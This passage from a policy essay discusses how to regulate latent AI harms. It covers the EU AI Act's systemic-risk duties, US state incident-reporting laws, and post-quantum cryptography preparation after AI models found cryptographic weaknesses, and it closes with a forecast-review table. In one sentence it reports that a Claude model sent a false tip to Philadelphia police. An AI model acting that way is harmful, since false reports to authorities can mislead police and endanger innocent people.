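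The proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models, which can write a cover letter, answer a medical question or help with a cyberattack. Such a model has no single purpose that a legislator could put on a list. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, 19 months after the proposal. The EU's governments and parliament added rules for these models during the negotiations, and the rules became part of the final law in 2024.

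The Commission looked beyond the headlines when it listed high-risk uses. It included lending from the start, although wrongful loan refusals rarely make the news. However, all the listed uses already existed. The Commission could add others later, but only within the eight areas the proposal named, such as education and policing. This made the law flexible, as Collingridge had recommended, but not in the way that general-purpose models required.

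The final Act covers some harms that have not happened yet. It presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Developers can follow a 2025 code of practice to meet these duties. The risks it requires them to assess include loss of control and help with biological weapons.

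These rules began to apply in August 2025. According to BISI, the Commission's powers to enforce them were to begin on 2 August 2026, so on that timetable it can now fine developers who break them. Lawmakers wrote the rules for high-risk uses before they added these, but most of the high-risk rules were not due to apply until 2 August 2026, a year later. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing them further, to December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses, partly because the technical standards for companies were not ready.

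The focus on existing uses slowed the EU down but did not stop lawmakers from covering newer dangers, partly because ChatGPT came out before negotiations had finished. If it had come out two years later, the EU might have had to amend a law it had already passed.

### Duties to report hidden harms

Several American states have passed laws requiring the largest AI developers to disclose more. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish safety frameworks explaining how they manage severe risks and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects employees who report dangers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation.

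Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027, and from 2028 it will require large developers to have an independent audit every year. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls it the first state law with such a requirement (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026). An independent auditor can look for problems that a company has overlooked or would prefer not to find.

Requiring companies to report incidents can make harms easier to measure. Japan had monthly counts of the surge in data breaches in autumn 2026 because companies there must report them. Britain's cybersecurity agency described a similar rise only as "marked".

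But the state laws are mainly about disasters. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. An accumulative harm has no single incident. If a million people slowly stopped checking what their chatbots told them, developers would have nothing to report, however much total damage this did.

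Smaller incidents can also fall outside California's reporting law. The false tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to Philadelphia police injured nobody, so Anthropic probably would not have had to report it.

The deadlines also depend on what a company notices. In California, the 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident, so a developer that never searches its records doesn't have to report any incidents they contain. Audits may help if auditors check how thoroughly developers search.

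Most organisations that use AI are outside these laws too, because they don't develop it. These include a bank that wrongly refuses loans, a hospital whose doctors lose skills and a police force that arrests the wrong person. The laws also barely cover AI that works as its owner wants. A government that tracks its opponents with accurate facial recognition has had no safety incident, and neither has a company that uses AI to gain control of a market. The experts in the Delphi study considered the concentration of power one of the hardest risks to reduce, and it is unlikely to show up in incident reports.

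Governments would need other kinds of data to find these harms. Lenders could give regulators enough records to compare refusals between groups, and hospitals could report how well doctors do when the AI is off. AI companies could let independent researchers follow volunteer chatbot users over several years. This would all cost money, and the data on borrowers and chatbot users would raise privacy problems. A regulator should therefore start by collecting data on harms where a bad result would change what it does.

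### How preparation helped with cryptography

Cryptography offers a recent example of preparing for a danger before it arrives. Much of the encryption on the internet depends on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, such as finding the prime factors of a huge number. In 1994 Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer, which calculates using the physics of very small particles, could solve some of these problems quickly. No quantum computer can yet break the encryption in use, but in 2016 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets American technical standards, began looking for replacements based on different mathematics. It published the first three finished standards on 13 August 2024 (NIST, 2024).

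The danger then came from a different source. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased AI models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses had always existed in the mathematics. The companies said they posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's new standards. They had told the American government first, and they did not name the algorithms or publish their methods.

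Because of this secrecy, outsiders can't judge how serious the discovery is. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat to* (2026) notes that neither the companies nor the government had said whether the flaws weaken the affected systems or break them completely. Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026) quotes a post by Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed and called the discovery "a big deal". It also quotes a report that British officials had confirmed the discovery and saw "no immediate threat".

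One of the main benefits of preparation was that it saved time. NIST took about eight years to get from its search to finished standards, so the same process started in December 2026 would not finish until 2034.

Having a replacement ready also allowed officials to give useful advice without revealing the flaws. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) told those who run America's most sensitive government systems to speed up their move to the new standards. Without a replacement, a public warning would have alerted attackers that flaws existed, and defenders could have done little about them.

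Companies could bring their deadlines forward partly because some of the work was already done. Anthropic and OpenAI moved the switch for their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027. Cloudflare (2026) moved its deadline from 2029 to 2027. According to GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next* (2026), 73 percent of people's connections to Cloudflare's network already use the new methods to agree on a secret key.

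However, that 73 percent covers only one of the two jobs encryption does when someone visits a website, which is agreeing on a secret key to keep messages private. The other job, checking that the website is genuine, still relies on the old algorithms. Replacing the key exchange first made sense because a spy can record messages today and read them years later, but can't go back and impersonate a website in the past. If the old algorithms fail soon, though, impersonation becomes an urgent problem too. The figure also leaves out the separate connection between Cloudflare and the website's own server, and that connection may be less secure.

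Many organisations had done much less. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the NSA was still telling them to list where they use the vulnerable algorithms and to decide what to do about equipment that cannot be updated. Some equipment on sale now may be impossible to secure later, according to *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026). New purchases for national security systems do not have to use the new algorithms until 1 January 2027, more than two years after NIST finished the standards.

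Official deadlines were also years away. An executive order earlier in 2026 had moved the federal deadline from 2035 to 2030. In October NIST published its final timetable, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*, by Moody, Perlner and colleagues (2026). EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026) reports that the timetable gave federal agencies until 2030 to replace their key-agreement methods and until 2031 to replace digital signatures. It did not fully disallow the old algorithms until after 2035.

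In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had already reported that researchers using a Claude model had significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed new signature scheme. No working system was affected, but the result showed that AI could find weaknesses that human experts had missed. A government with a trigger commitment could have agreed beforehand to bring the deadlines forward after such a warning.

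A deadline cannot protect messages that spies have already recorded. The NSA says adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to read once they are able to. For secrets that must be kept for decades, every year of delay before 2026 may have done permanent damage, and nobody will know the extent of it until someone reads them.

The replacements may eventually need replacing too. In the same week as the NSA's warning, Anthropic published research that weakens the mathematics behind two of the new standards. Anthropic found no practical way to break them, but said it was "somewhat less confident" in them over the long run. NIST (2026) assessed the research and remains confident in its standards. Security specialists recommend "crypto-agility", which means building systems so that their owners can replace an algorithm without rebuilding everything else. This is close to Collingridge's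 advice to keep decisions easy to reverse, and it helps whether the next threat to an algorithm comes from AI or from a quantum computer.

Cryptography is an easier case than most latent harms because experts agreed on the danger, a technical solution existed, and a respected public body could choose it. Nobody has a tested solution for a government that no longer needs its citizens. But a government can still take some of the same early steps, such as finding out which of its services depend on AI and making sure people can still run them.

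### How to review a decision

A decision made on incomplete evidence needs a plan for revising it. The simplest plan is to write down the forecast, the warning sign, the date for checking, and what to do if the sign appears. The table gives three examples with invented figures.

| Harm | Forecast | Warning sign | Response | Date for checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors lose skill | 30% chance that detection of bowel growths without AI falls by 3 points nationally by 2030 | A fall of 3 points at five or more hospitals | Regular sessions without AI | December 2027 |
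| A popular chatbot favours one party | 10% chance in the next national election | Independent testers find a consistent slant | The developer must explain and correct it | Three months before the vote |
| Agencies keep using weak cryptography | 40% chance that most miss the 2030 deadline | Fewer than half have listed their vulnerable systems | Extra money and staff | June 2027 |

The forecast needs a probability, a date and exact wording, and the warning sign has to be something that somebody will measure. The sign should appear early enough to leave time for the response. If hospitals need a year to organise sessions without AI, a sign that appears only when patients start dying of missed cancers comes too late. The record should name the person who will check the sign and the person with the authority to act on it, because otherwise each may wait for the other.

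A warning is easy to forget when nothing happens, so the date for checking it matters. If the government's advisers had written down in March 1976 how many more swine flu cases they expected by September, the lack of cases would have been a reason to keep the vaccine in storage.

On the chosen date, the reviewer compares what happened with the forecast and changes the probability if necessary. If the harm has not occurred, the reviewer should record what prevented it and check whether anyone looked for the sign. If five hospitals measured their doctors' skills and found no change, the danger is probably smaller than it seemed. If no hospital measured them, there is no reason to lower the forecast, and the next step is to fund the measurement and set a new date.
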